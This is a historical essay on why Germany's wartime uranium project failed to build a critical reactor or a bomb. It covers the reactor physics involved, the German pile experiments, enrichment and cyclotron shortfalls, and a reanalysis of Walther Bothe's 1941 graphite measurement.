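# Why Germany's wartime uranium project failed to move fast

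## What was the German uranium project, and what would a bomb have needed?

The German uranium project ran from 1939 to 1945 and investigated whether nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, could supply power or explosives. Its members called it the Uranverein, or Uranium Club. They worked in university departments, at an army test site south of Berlin, and in the institutes of the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, Germany's main research organisation outside the universities. From September 1939 until 1942 they answered to the Army Ordnance Office (Heereswaffenamt), which developed the German army's weapons.

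Germany began with a lead. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, discovered fission in December 1938. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of quantum mechanics, had stayed in the country. The army opened a section for nuclear matters in June 1939. Popp and de Klerk (2023) point out in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* that when war broke out that September, this was the first military office for nuclear power in the world. Yet when Allied troops arrived in the spring of 1945, the project still had no reactor that could keep itself running, and nobody in it had worked on designing a bomb. In the United States, Enrico Fermi's group had started a reactor on 2 December 1942, and American bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

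To understand what was missing in Germany, one has to know which steps led from the discovery of fission to a bomb, and which of those steps depended on others.

### From fission to a critical pile

When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. The split releases millions of times the energy of a chemical reaction, along with two or three neutrons. If those neutrons split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, the result is a chain reaction, the process that powers both reactors and bombs.

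A chain reaction is difficult to sustain in natural uranium, which is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with the same chemistry but slightly different weights. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which splits readily. The rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting. Neutrons leave a fission at about 20 million metres per second and slow down as they collide with nuclei in the uranium. At intermediate speeds, uranium-238 captures them very easily, so the chain reaction dies out in a solid block of natural uranium.

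At much lower speeds, a couple of thousand metres per second, a neutron in natural uranium is more likely to cause fission than to be captured. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about ninety early reactor experiments in six countries, puts the chance that a slow neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus at over 200 times the chance that a uranium-238 nucleus captures it. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about 7 of uranium-235 and 993 of uranium-238, so the odds favour fission only modestly, by roughly 7 × 200 = 1,400 to 993.

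A reactor on natural uranium therefore has to slow its neutrons outside the uranium. The builder spreads lumps or plates of uranium through a moderator, a material made of light atoms. Neutrons leave the uranium, slow down by colliding with those atoms, and then re-enter the uranium. In the 1940s physicists called the assembly a pile, and the early ones were often literally piles of material.

The moderator must not absorb many neutrons. Physicists express how readily a nucleus absorbs a neutron as a capture cross section, which has the dimensions of an area. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) compares this to shooting at a barn wall, where doubling the wall's area doubles the chance of a hit. The unit is the barn, equal to 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Heisenberg's first table for the army, in December 1939, gave 0.3 barns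 for ordinary hydrogen and 0.003 barns for both deuterium and carbon. That factor of a hundred rules out ordinary water as a moderator for natural uranium. It leaves heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, and very pure graphite, which is a form of carbon. The carbon figure was a theoretical estimate, and Heisenberg warned that the less certain values in the table could be wrong by 50 percent or more.

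A pile's reproduction factor, *k*, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At *k* = 1 the pile is critical, and the reaction sustains itself. At *k* = 0.9, a hundred fissions lead to ninety, those ninety to eighty-one, and after twenty rounds only about twelve remain. Experimenters can still use such a pile to tell how close a design is to working, by putting a steady neutron source in the middle and counting neutrons. Each source neutron gives rise to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in all, or ten when *k* = 0.9. Every German pile was subcritical, meaning that its *k* was below 1.

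Even with good materials, a pile must be large enough to sustain a chain reaction, because neutrons escape through its surface while fissions happen throughout its volume. Fermi's first critical pile, in Chicago, used some 385 tons of graphite and about 46 tons of uranium metal and oxide.

### What a bomb needs

A pile cannot serve as a bomb because it runs on slow neutrons, which make the chain reaction too slow. As a rough estimate, a neutron that travels ten centimetres between fissions takes about 50 microseconds if it is slow, and about 5 nanoseconds if it is fast, as neutrons fresh from a fission are. If every fission causes two more, the number of fissions grows from one to the number of nuclei in a kilogram of uranium in about eighty doublings. These take about four milliseconds with slow neutrons, and the heat wrecks the assembly long before the end. With fast neutrons they take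 less than a microsecond, so a great deal of energy is released before the metal has moved far.

A bomb has no moderator to slow its neutrons. Uranium-235 splits far more readily than uranium-238 when neutrons are slow, but its advantage is much smaller when they are fast, and fast neutrons seldom split uranium-238. The explosive therefore has to be nearly pure uranium-235, or another material that splits as easily. Heisenberg told the army in December 1939 that an explosion could "only occur in almost pure U 235". He was right, although Popp and de Klerk show that his argument was mistaken because it assumed that the neutrons would still slow down.

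The critical mass is the smallest amount of such material that can sustain a chain reaction. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, estimated it for a fast-neutron chain reaction in a 1940 memorandum. In the Nuclear Museum's online text, they proposed to treat "a few hundred pounds of uranium" and separate out the uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium and so would come to a few pounds. According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), their estimate of the critical mass was far too low but their analysis was sound.

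There were two ways to get the material. One was enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235 above its natural level. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 react chemically in the same way, so they can be separated only by a process that uses their tiny difference in mass. In 1939 the only working technique, mass spectroscopy, produced micrograms, while a bomb needed at least kilograms.

The other way to obtain a bomb explosive was to make it in a reactor. Uranium-238 that captures a neutron becomes uranium-239, which decays into element 93 and then into element 94, later named plutonium. Plutonium splits as readily as uranium-235, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it from the spent uranium with ordinary chemical methods. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a young theorist close to Heisenberg, described this possibility to the army in July 1940, proposing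 element 93 as the explosive. An American paper that reached Berlin the same summer pointed to element 94.

Enriching uranium did not require a reactor, but it required an industry that did not exist. Making plutonium required a critical pile, to prove that a chain reaction could be sustained, and then far more powerful reactors to produce plutonium in quantity. Reed gives the normal power of Fermi's pile as about half a watt. The reactors that bred plutonium for the American bombs, at Hanford in Washington State, had a design power of 250 million watts each.

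### What is being timed

Compression means reaching a research goal much faster than the field's ordinary pace would allow. One way to do this is a crash programme, which gets priority for money, people and industry, and runs steps in parallel that would normally follow one another. Germany's Army Ordnance Office wanted a self-sustaining pile before work began on a practical reactor, military uses or an explosive. By contrast, Popp and de Klerk note that the American government launched the Manhattan Project, its bomb programme, without waiting for such a pile.

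The Americans took just under four years to get from the discovery of fission to a critical pile, and another two years and eight months to get from there to the bombing of Hiroshima. Germany had six years and four months between the discovery and the arrival of Allied troops, and did not build a critical pile in that time.

The ordinary pace of fission research is harder to establish, because nearly everyone who worked on fission in the 1940s did so during a war or under pressure from another country's bomb. Reed's survey offers a rough guide. The first critical pile outside the United States was Canadian and started up on 5 September 1945. The first Soviet pile followed on 25 December 1946. Both projects had help: the Canadians had colleagues in the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet builders had an American design that spies had obtained. Germany's lack of a critical pile in April 1945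 looks less strange beside these dates than beside the Chicago pile, and the American speed stands out more. But Germany had started early, and the slow pace of the field does not explain why nobody there worked on a bomb at all.

### The project in outline

The German uranium project began with two separate approaches to the authorities in April 1939. One came from Göttingen, where the physicist Wilhelm Hanle gave a talk on fission and his senior colleague Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education. The letter reached Abraham Esau, a physicist who headed the Reich Bureau of Standards and ran the physics section of the Reich Research Council, a civilian body under the ministry. Esau called a meeting in late April, which led to the first Uranium Club.

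On 24 April Paul Harteck, a physical chemist in Hamburg, and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office about the prospect of a very powerful explosive. Their motive was more financial than military. "The War Office had the money and so we went to them", Harteck recalled in an interview quoted in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant 2002). The matter went to Kurt Diebner, an army physicist who knew both explosives and nuclear physics. He became head of the new nuclear section in June.

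Around the outbreak of war the army pushed Esau aside, and Diebner called the country's nuclear physicists to Berlin for two meetings, on 16 and 26 September 1939. Walther Bothe, a leading experimentalist from Heidelberg who would later measure how graphite absorbs neutrons, came to the first, and Heisenberg to the second. According to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939-1945. Myths and Facts* (2016), Heisenberg's task was to find out how real the possibility of a bomb was. So the army had ordered a feasibility study, with a weapon as one possible outcome. Kant also judges that the project was not a direct bomb programme at first.

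Heisenberg set out the theory of the reactor in two reports, in December 1939 and February 1940. He became the project's leading scientific voice but never formally headed it. In January 1940 the army took over much of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and made Diebner its acting director. Harteck later led work on enrichment and heavy water. Pile experiments began in 1940 and continued in several cities.

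In December 1941, with the German advance stalled before Moscow, the army reviewed the project, and during 1942 it returned control to the Reich Research Council. Esau became head of the project again late that year. Walther Gerlach, an experimental physicist from Munich, replaced him in January 1944. By then air raids were driving the institutes out of Berlin, and Heisenberg's group set up its last pile in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, a village in the south-west. Kant dates that experiment to February 1945. According to Reed, however, the group was ordered out of Berlin only on 30 January and took most of another month to start rebuilding the pile, so late February is the earliest likely date and March is more plausible. The pile came close to going critical but did not. American troops took the village on 23 April, and that summer the Allies held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English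 country house with microphones in the walls.

### The rival explanations

People have argued about the reasons ever since, and often about Heisenberg in particular. Kant cites two books from the 1990s as the extremes. Thomas Powers portrayed Heisenberg as a resistance fighter, while Paul Rose portrayed him as a liar and, where the bomb was concerned, a poor physicist. Most accounts combine several causes, but a cause that explains why Germany had no working pile may not explain why it did no bomb work.

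- Heisenberg blamed a faulty measurement after the war: Bothe's result of January 1941 made graphite look useless and left the project dependent on scarce heavy water.
- Park and colleagues hold that the choice against graphite was a rational one, because Germany lacked the pure petroleum coke needed to make it well enough.
- Some blame fragmentation, with the work spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities, by Popp and de Klerk's count, and with rivalry and secrecy between the groups.
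- Max von Laue, a physicist detained at Farm Hall, wrote to his son that Germany would never have given its physicists British or American resources, in a letter that Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, quotes.
- Reed (2025), in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, a review of that history, points to a decision about priorities between autumn 1941 and mid-1942, when the Germans concluded that a bomb would be too difficult to make during the war.
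- Weizsäcker told the other detainees that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, and Popp and de Klerk argue that both the scientists and the army office avoided progress that might have drawn politicians towards a bomb.
- Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of the American mission that investigated the project, thought that the Germans had wanted a bomb and had failed to understand how it differed from a reactor.

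## How far did the project get, and when did it fall behind?

In reactor physics, the German and American groups reached about the same point in the middle of 1942. Each had built a small pile in which uranium and a moderator together released more neutrons than they absorbed. Fermi had a critical pile by December, while the Germans still had none in 1945. The Germans fell behind earlier in producing material for a bomb. American chemists had made and tested plutonium by May 1941, which nobody in Germany ever did, and German work on enrichment never went beyond laboratory scale.

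### Twenty-two piles

Popp and de Klerk count 22 German pile experiments between 1940 and 1945: ten in Berlin, six at the army's test site at Gottow, four in Leipzig, one in Hamburg and the last at Haigerloch. Experimenters usually compared the number of neutrons that reached the outside of the pile with the number given off by the source in the middle.

After Harteck's dry-ice pile in Hamburg in early summer 1940, most of the early experiments used paraffin wax or ordinary water, because heavy water was scarce and the army had decided against graphite. Paraffin and water are both rich in ordinary hydrogen, so none of these piles could have gone critical. In Berlin at the end of 1940, Heisenberg and Karl Wirtz, an experimentalist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, stacked 6,800 kilograms of uranium oxide in layers with paraffin and found a net loss of neutrons. Such piles were still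 useful because the size of the loss changed with the arrangement. Popp and de Klerk report that Heisenberg twice halved the loss by improving his design.

The arrangement matters because neutrons have to leave the uranium before they slow down. In a wide, flat plate, a neutron moving sideways has to travel a long way to get out, but it can leave a cube or a short cylinder quickly in any direction. The gap between the pieces matters too. If it is narrow, neutrons reach the next piece before they have slowed down, and if it is very wide, the moderator absorbs too many of them.

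Heisenberg preferred plates because, according to Popp and de Klerk, they were easier to calculate and an experiment interested him only as the answer to a theory. Diebner turned to cubes in the first half of 1942. His first pile at Gottow, as Reed describes it, held about 25 tons of uranium oxide in 6,802 cubical holes in a honeycomb of paraffin, and it gave no gain. For the second, in April 1943, Diebner's group froze 108 cubes of uranium metal, each five centimetres across, into some 200 kilograms of heavy water. This pile used only about 230 kilograms of uranium but did better than any earlier German pile. In the third, late that year, 240 cubes hung on fine wires in 590 kilograms of liquid heavy water.

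Heisenberg's group nevertheless built its next two piles from plates, in the spring and the late autumn or winter of 1944, and changed to cubes only for Haigerloch. The plates wasted neutrons, but it is hard to blame them for the lack of a critical pile. All of these piles were small, and the last plate pile, which had a ten-ton graphite jacket to reflect neutrons back, still gave the project's best multiplication up to then.

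### The Leipzig pile of spring 1942

The fourth Leipzig pile, L-IV, was the experiment that came closest to putting Germany ahead. The physicist Robert Döpel built it to Heisenberg's design, with help from one technician and his wife Klara, a lawyer. Their previous pile, in the late summer and autumn of 1941, had combined about 160 kilograms of heavy water with 140 kilograms of uranium oxide and produced no measurable gain. For L-IV they used powdered uranium metal, which they packed in layers with 140 kilograms of heavy water inside two aluminium hemispheres. They bolted the hemispheres into a sphere about 80 centimetres across and sank it in a tank of water. Reed's survey puts the uranium at over 750 kilograms. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) gives 570 kilograms. Reed worked on both, so the later figure may be a correction.

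Between March and May 1942, more neutrons escaped from the sphere than the source at its centre supplied. Every neutron comes from either the source or a fission, and is either absorbed or escapes, so fission must have been producing more neutrons than the materials absorbed. Only the sphere's small size stopped the reaction from sustaining itself. In *Der experimentelle Nachweis der effektiven Neutronenvermehrung in einem Kugel-Schichten-System*, Döpel, Döpel and Heisenberg (1942) presented the result as experimental proof that neutrons had multiplied. Heisenberg and Robert Döpel predicted that about ten tons of solid uranium metal and five tons of heavy water would make a self-sustaining pile.

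The size of the gain is less clear. Popp and de Klerk put it at 1 percent of the neutron flux. Waltham (1998), in *An Early History of Heavy Water*, gives an increase of 13 percent but doesn't explain what is being compared. The natural reading is that 13 percent more neutrons left the sphere than the source emitted. But Reed gives 6 percent for the same ratio in Diebner's third pile and calls it the best result up to then, which cannot be right if Leipzig had already reached 13 percent. Either the figures measure different things or at least one of them is wrong. The size hardly matters for the argument about feasibility, because any real net gain would be enough.

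Uranium powder catches fire easily. A fire destroyed one Leipzig sphere in December 1941, and another destroyed its successor, L-IV, on 23 June 1942. In Reed's account, hydrogen released from the surrounding water exploded. Heisenberg and Döpel barely escaped injury, and they lost both the uranium and the heavy water. Döpel recommended solid metal for all future piles, and Leipzig built no more piles.

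Arnold (2014), in *Zu einem autobiographischen Brief von Robert Doepel an Fritz Stratmann*, writes that Leipzig gained an experimental lead in spring 1942, which Chicago finally eliminated in December. Popp and de Klerk disagree, arguing that similar American experiments were already achieving higher neutron multiplication. Reed's dates support Arnold, but they put Leipzig ahead by only weeks. Fermi's pile of March and April 1942 was still losing neutrons overall, and the first American pile with a net gain appears in reports from June and July.

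### From parity to a gap in tonnage

The reproduction factor, *k*, can describe either a pile as built, accounting for the neutrons that escape, or the same mixture in an infinitely large pile, where none can escape. Comparing the two programmes requires keeping these values separate. L-IV showed that *k* for its mixture would exceed 1 in an infinite pile. Fermi's ninth "exponential" pile, one of a series of test piles, showed the same for its mixture, with a value of about 1.004. On that measure the programmes were level, and Popp and colleagues accept that they ran roughly in parallel until then.

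The American and German projects were already working on very different scales. Fermi's group built 29 exponential piles in 1942, more than the Germans built during the whole war. The group used them to compare graphite from three suppliers, uranium of varying purity, and different spacings, and raised *k* from 0.87 in the first pile to about 1.04 in the best oxide pile that autumn. After the Leipzig fire, the Germans did not have another heavy-water pile until Diebner's frozen one ten months later. Heisenberg's group had to wait until the spring of 1944, when its new bunker laboratory in Berlin was ready.

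The quantities below are approximate and metric. The 385 tons of graphite usually quoted for Fermi's first critical pile are American tons, or about 350,000 kilograms.

| Pile | Date | Uranium | Moderator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig L-IV | spring 1942 | 570 kg metal powder | 140 kg heavy water | net gain, subcritical |
| Fermi's exponential pile 9 | summer 1942 | not stated; 3,900 kg oxide in a pile earlier that year | 32,000 kg graphite | *k* just above 1 if infinitely large |
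| Chicago Pile-1 | December 1942 | 5,600 kg metal and 36,000 kg oxide | 350,000 kg graphite | critical |
| X-10, Oak Ridge | November 1943 | over 100,000 kg metal at full load | over 600,000 kg graphite | critical |
| Chicago Pile-3 | May 1944 | 2,500 kg metal | 6,300 kg heavy water | critical |
| Haigerloch B-VIII | spring 1945 | 1,500 kg metal | 1,500 kg heavy water | subcritical |

Tonnage alone exaggerates the gap. Heavy water slows neutrons over a shorter distance than graphite does, so a heavy-water pile can be much more compact. The fair comparison for Haigerloch, the last German pile, is Chicago Pile-3, the first heavy-water pile to go critical. Haigerloch still had only about 60 percent as much uranium and a quarter as much heavy water, nearly a year later.

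Germany made too little uranium metal to match the larger American piles. Popp and colleagues put total wartime production at about 13,700 kilograms. The X-10 reactor, only a pilot plant for the Hanford reactors, needed roughly twice as much to go critical. Refining and allocation limited production, rather than a shortage of ore. Popp and de Klerk note that 370 tonnes of uranium oxide reached Germany from occupied Belgium, and that the research programme used none of it.

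German ideas about reactors were better than one would expect from these numbers. Alvin Weinberg and Lothar Nordheim, two reactor physicists from the Manhattan Project, judged that the German approach was "in no way inferior to ours" and in some respects superior. Popp and de Klerk take this judgment seriously, but point out that it covers only parts of reactor physics and that Weinberg and Nordheim seem to have missed the weaknesses in the reactor geometry.

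### What the Haigerloch pile lacked

For B-VIII, the pile at Haigerloch, Heisenberg's group hung 664 of Diebner's uranium cubes on 78 wires in a cylindrical vessel with a graphite jacket. The neutron count rose as they pumped in heavy water, but the reaction was still not self-sustaining when the vessel was full.

Heisenberg wrote after the war that a little more uranium would probably have been enough, and that the pile's volume needed to be larger by "not quite half" to reach critical size. That would have meant roughly 2,100 litres of heavy water instead of 1,400. Later calculations do not support this, although they disagree about how far the pile was from critical.

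In 2009 Grasso and colleagues, a team of Italian nuclear engineers, calculated a *k* of about 0.85. They attributed the low value to the spacing of the cubes, which stood only 5 to 8 centimetres apart. By their estimate, a neutron needs about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down fully. In *Nuclear Forensics of the B8*, Park, Zhao and colleagues reject the 0.85 on two grounds. First, the Italian model replaced each chain of cubes with a uniform cylinder. In a real cube, the outer layer shields the inside from neutrons of intermediate speed, so uranium-238 captures fewer of them and *k* is higher. Second, Heisenberg had recorded a multiplication of 6.7, which had seemed to confirm the Italian result because it gives a *k* of 0.85 if each source neutron gives rise to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons. But that formula does not apply, because Heisenberg's figure was a ratio between neutron counts at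 two places in the apparatus.

Park and colleagues rebuilt the pile in a computer simulation that follows individual neutrons, and obtained a *k* of 0.938. A separate 2019 calculation by the Serbian physicist Pešić, which also modelled the real cubes, gave 0.945. The two results are close enough to suggest that 0.85 is too low. For an infinitely large pile, Park and colleagues found a *k* of about 1.116, close to the 1.11 that Heisenberg and Wirtz derived from their measurements. The mixture was therefore good enough, but the pile was too small. About 16 percent of its neutrons escaped or ended up in the surrounding materials. To go critical, it would have needed at least 1,500 cubes and 3,390 litres of heavy water, more than twice what it had of each.

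The Italian point about spacing is partly right. In Park and colleagues' model, the cubes were on average 8.7 centimetres apart, while most fission neutrons needed about 18 centimetres of heavy water to slow down. But wider gaps would have required more heavy water, which the group could not get.

The people in the cellar were probably lucky that the pile stayed subcritical. It had no control rods, only a block of cadmium, a strong neutron absorber, to throw in if the reaction ran out of control. Heisenberg believed that a pile would stabilize itself at about 800 degrees Celsius, because hotter uranium captures more of the neutrons that are slowing down. Reed calls this a mistake, as do Popp and de Klerk, because neutrons in a reactor slow down mainly in the moderator. Popp and de Klerk think that an experimenter who reached criticality with such equipment would not have survived.

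### Enrichment stayed in the laboratory

Harteck and Groth began their enrichment work in 1939 with the separation tube, which Klaus Clusius and Gerhard Dickel had developed the year before. It is a tall tube of gas with a hot core and a cold outer wall, so the gas rises near the core and sinks near the wall. Lighter molecules drift slightly towards the core, and the lighter isotope gathers at the top. The tube has no moving parts and worked well for light elements.

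Uranium has only one practical gaseous compound, uranium hexafluoride. Its molecules weigh 349 units with uranium-235 and 352 with uranium-238, a difference of less than 1 percent. Popp and colleagues explain that the tube separated them far less well than Harteck and Groth had expected because the molecules are large and soft. Harteck and Groth gave it up in the autumn of 1941. The Americans had the same difficulty. Their thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7 to 0.86 percent, but they had other, much larger plants to enrich the uranium further.

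Harteck and Groth then turned to the centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. Its effect depends on the difference between the two masses rather than their ratio, so it suits a heavy element like uranium. They took the design from Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, and had the Anschütz company build it. Shortages and air raids delayed the work. After the war, Beams studied the German results and concluded that the Germans in 1945 were still far behind where his own group had been at the end of 1943, when the Manhattan Project dropped the centrifuge.

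Centrifuges were a good choice in the long run, since they are now the cheapest way to enrich uranium. But making them practical took many years of work on materials, and Popp and colleagues judge that after autumn 1941 the project had only a fraction of the time a breakthrough would have required.

### No cyclotron, no plutonium

German physicists had known since the summer of 1940 that a reactor should produce element 94 and that the element should make an explosive. To learn anything more they needed a sample, and before reactors existed only a cyclotron could provide one. A cyclotron drives charged particles in a widening spiral between the poles of a magnet. When the beam hits a suitable target, it releases far more neutrons than a radium source can.

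At Berkeley in California, Glenn Seaborg's group had used a cyclotron to make 0.3 micrograms of plutonium-239 by late March 1941. By late May the group had shown that plutonium-239 splits even more readily than uranium-235. With the neutron sources at his institute in Berlin, Hahn could make new substances only in picograms, or millionths of a microgram. That was too little to study chemically. Counting radioactive decays would not have helped, because plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years and a picogram of it undergoes only about eight decays an hour.

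In 1939, 14 cyclotrons were running worldwide: nine in the United States, two each in England and Japan, and one in Denmark. Another 27 were under construction. Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn. Bothe was building a cyclotron in Heidelberg without army support, but it did not run until the autumn of 1944. Leipzig began planning one in 1937 but never got beyond paperwork. A cyclotron for the Reich Postal Ministry's research centre was still unfinished when the war ended. Popp and colleagues call the army's neglect of cyclotrons one of the story's unresolved riddles. They also think that a machine ordered in mid-1940 would probably have come too late to help a bomb programme.

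That left two cyclotrons in occupied cities. The one in Paris was still under construction in Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory when the German army arrived. Wolfgang Gentner, a Heidelberg physicist who had worked with the Berkeley machine, got it running in the winter of 1941–42. But Gentner had agreed with Joliot-Curie to keep it out of military work, and Popp and de Klerk write that a technician made sure it was out of order whenever a member of the Uranium Club wanted to use it. The army recalled Gentner for being too friendly to the French, and his successor did the same as he had.

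The cyclotron at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen was already working and would have been well suited to studying plutonium. Popp and de Klerk credit Heisenberg with blocking plans to move it to Berlin, while Waltham writes that Bohr forbade anyone from the Axis countries to use it. Both accounts may be true, and the Uranium Club got nothing from the machine. In June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, offered to have cyclotrons built in Germany at least as large as the American ones. Heisenberg declined, saying the Germans lacked experience. Popp and de Klerk find this answer nonsensical, given what Gentner had already done.

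The closest German chemists came to plutonium (element 94) was element 93, which decays into plutonium within days and is therefore easier to detect. Kurt Starke, at Hahn's institute, identified element 93 and published the result in 1942. The Army Ordnance Office reviewed the project in February of that year and praised plutonium as a possible explosive in the introduction and conclusion of its report, but none of the about 140 secret reports used for the technical part dealt with plutonium.

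## Did a wrong graphite measurement cost Germany a reactor?

The last German pile, at Haigerloch, had less than half the heavy water it needed. The Americans avoided that shortage by building their first critical pile with graphite, which industry already made for electrodes. According to the best-known explanation of the German failure, the project lost this option in January 1941, when Walther Bothe overestimated how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons.

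Bothe's figure for how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons was too high. But the graphite he tested was a poor moderator, and the army had other reasons to prefer heavy water.

### How Bothe came to be blamed

The story that a wrong graphite measurement cost Germany a reactor goes back to Heisenberg. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, the historian Walker compares the article Heisenberg published in November 1946 with a surviving draft. In the draft, Heisenberg wrote that Bothe's measurement had been a mistake that held back the entire project. Bothe protested, and Heisenberg accepted a milder wording. Heisenberg's English version, *Research in Germany on the Technical Application of Atomic Energy* (1947), left open whether the error came from neglected impurities or faulty theory. Walker points out that Heisenberg had by then read the official American account of the bomb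 project and knew that the Americans had succeeded with graphite.

Heisenberg was blunter twenty years later, in August 1967, when he told Ermenc, an American professor, that Bothe had left air between the graphite blocks and had forgotten that nitrogen absorbs neutrons (Ermenc, *Interview mit Werner Heisenberg*). When Ermenc asked whether anyone had checked the result, Heisenberg replied that there were so few groups that "we never did an experiment twice".

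But a few weeks earlier, in a 1967 interview with Der Spiegel, he had warned against overestimating the influence of Bothe's result. He thought graphite would have been simpler, cheaper and faster to use than heavy water, and would probably have given Germany a critical reactor, though hardly before 1943 or 1944. By then, he said, nobody could have spared the resources to make plutonium with it.

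The simpler version of the story spread. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Go Off* called the rejection of graphite "a bad mistake", and the Nuclear Museum still describes Bothe's conclusion as erroneous. Reed (2020), in *Walther Bothe's Graphite*, called the measurement mistaken and said the resulting decision irreparably set back the German programme.

Heisenberg's wartime reports don't fit this story well. In February 1940 he told the army that his December 1939 report might have been too optimistic. He said that even if pure carbon had a neutron absorption cross-section of only 3 millibarns (thousandths of a barn), as he had assumed in that report, it might not be good enough for a reactor, although arranging the uranium in plates could help.

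That April, Karl-Heinz Höcker, a theorist at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, calculated that a carbon pile would multiply neutrons about a tenth as much as a heavy-water pile. If carbon's absorption cross-section were above 7.8 millibarns, the pile would not multiply them at all. Carbon was therefore in doubt well before Bothe made his famous measurement.

### What Bothe and Jensen measured

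Bothe had first tested graphite in the spring of 1940, using a 70-centimetre cube of rather uneven material. The result encouraged him, and in June he suggested building a pile of uranium oxide and carbon straight away. For the second test, he and his colleague Peter Jensen obtained better graphite from Siemens Plania, a leading German manufacturer of carbon products. Bothe thought it was probably the purest carbon made in large quantities. They cut the blocks to form a sphere 110 centimetres across with a neutron source at its centre, then wrapped the sphere in rubber and lowered it into a tank of water.

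The water slowed down some of the escaping neutrons, which then drifted back into the graphite. Bothe and Jensen measured the density of slow neutrons 6 and 50 centimetres from the centre, then repeated the measurement with a layer of cadmium around the sphere to stop the returning neutrons. The difference between the two runs gave the density of the returning neutrons. That density was 1.36 times as high at the outer point as at the inner one, because the graphite absorbed some of the neutrons on their way in.

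They used this ratio to calculate the diffusion length, *L*, a measure of how far slow neutrons spread through a material before it absorbs them. The result was 36 ± 2 centimetres, but Heisenberg's assumptions implied 61 centimetres.

The capture cross section follows from the diffusion length:

capture = 1 / (3 × *N*² × scattering × *L*²)

Here *N* is the number of carbon atoms per unit volume, and "scattering" is the cross section for deflecting a neutron rather than absorbing it. A neutron that is deflected many times doesn't get far from where it started, so a short diffusion length can result from strong absorption, strong scattering, or both.

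For the Siemens graphite, *N* was about 0.084 atoms per barn-centimetre. Bothe took the scattering cross section to be 4 barns, as Heisenberg had. The denominator is then 3 × 0.084² × 4 × 36², or about 110, and 1/110 of a barn is about 9.1 millibarns. Park and colleagues, who reworked the experiment, give 9.2. The small difference comes from rounding, which matters because the formula squares *N*. Using 0.08 for *N*, as they do in a similar calculation, would give 10 millibarns.

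This figure was for the graphite as delivered, with its impurities. To find the share due to impurities, Bothe and Jensen burned 3.6 kilograms of it, pressed the remaining 3.3 grams of ash into a small disk, and measured how many neutrons the disk absorbed. If impurities explained the whole gap between 61 and 36 centimetres, and the ash contained them all, the disk should have absorbed about 25 percent of the neutrons, but it absorbed only about 7 percent.

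The ash therefore seemed to account for only 1.7 of the 9.2 millibarns. That left 7.5 ± 1 millibarns for carbon itself, a range that included Höcker's limit of 7.8. Bothe concluded that even carbon free of mineral impurities could hardly serve as a moderator unless the uranium was enriched.

### Where the measurement went wrong

Carbon's absorption cross section in these conditions is about 3.2 millibarns, so Bothe's figure for the pure element was more than twice the true one. Part of the error came from the scattering cross section. Bothe and Fermi both used a value of about 4 barns, which came from a 1935 measurement at Columbia University in New York. Park and colleagues put it at 4.93 barns using a modern simulation of neutrons diffusing through graphite.

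With that value in the formula, a diffusion length of 36 centimetres gives about 7.4 millibarns for the Siemens graphite. Park and colleagues use 35.4 centimetres, which is within Bothe's margin of error, and get 7.7. So Bothe overestimated the absorption of the graphite itself by only about a fifth. His larger mistake was to attribute nearly all of it to carbon, when more than half was due to impurities.

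The main impurity was boron, which absorbs slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon does. In March 1940 Georg Joos, in Göttingen, had already warned the army that boron was the worst impurity and that more than about one atom of it per million atoms of carbon would be too much. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle had checked a range of materials, and only carbon made from sugar or starch passed. The Göttingen group also tried to remove the boron by passing a 300-ampere current through the graphite, but the boron stayed. Joos proposed that a chemical company make a few kilograms of carbon from sugar or starch for neutron tests. None of the reports that Park and colleagues translate describes such a test.

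Bothe knew this work but had two reasons to think his own graphite was free of boron. A spectral analysis of the graphite in his earlier cube had found none. Manufacturers also heat graphite to about 2,400 degrees Celsius, while burning it takes only about 700, so he reasoned that any impurity that had survived the furnace would surely remain in the ash.

The reasoning was sensible but wrong, because the ash contains only part of the boron that was in the graphite. During manufacture, some boron atoms become trapped in the carbon crystals in place of carbon atoms. When the carbon burns, this boron combines with oxygen and escapes as a gas. Chemists did not fully understand the process until the 1950s.

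Hanle came close to the answer in April 1941. He vaporised a little of the powdered Siemens graphite in an electric arc, instead of burning it to ash, and looked for boron's characteristic lines in the light. He found between 2 and 10 boron atoms per million carbon atoms, and calculated that 9 would explain the whole difference between Bothe's result and Heisenberg's estimate. He also suggested that some boron had escaped as boron monoxide when the graphite was burned. In March 1942 he narrowed the figure to between 6 and 8.

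When Park and colleagues simulated graphite with 7 parts per million of boron and a trace of cadmium, they got an absorption cross section of 7.72 millibarns, close to the 7.68 they had derived from Bothe's diffusion length. The closeness of the match must be partly luck, because the error in Bothe's diffusion length alone makes the absorption uncertain by about 11 percent. Still, two independent measurements, one of neutrons and one of light, give consistent results.

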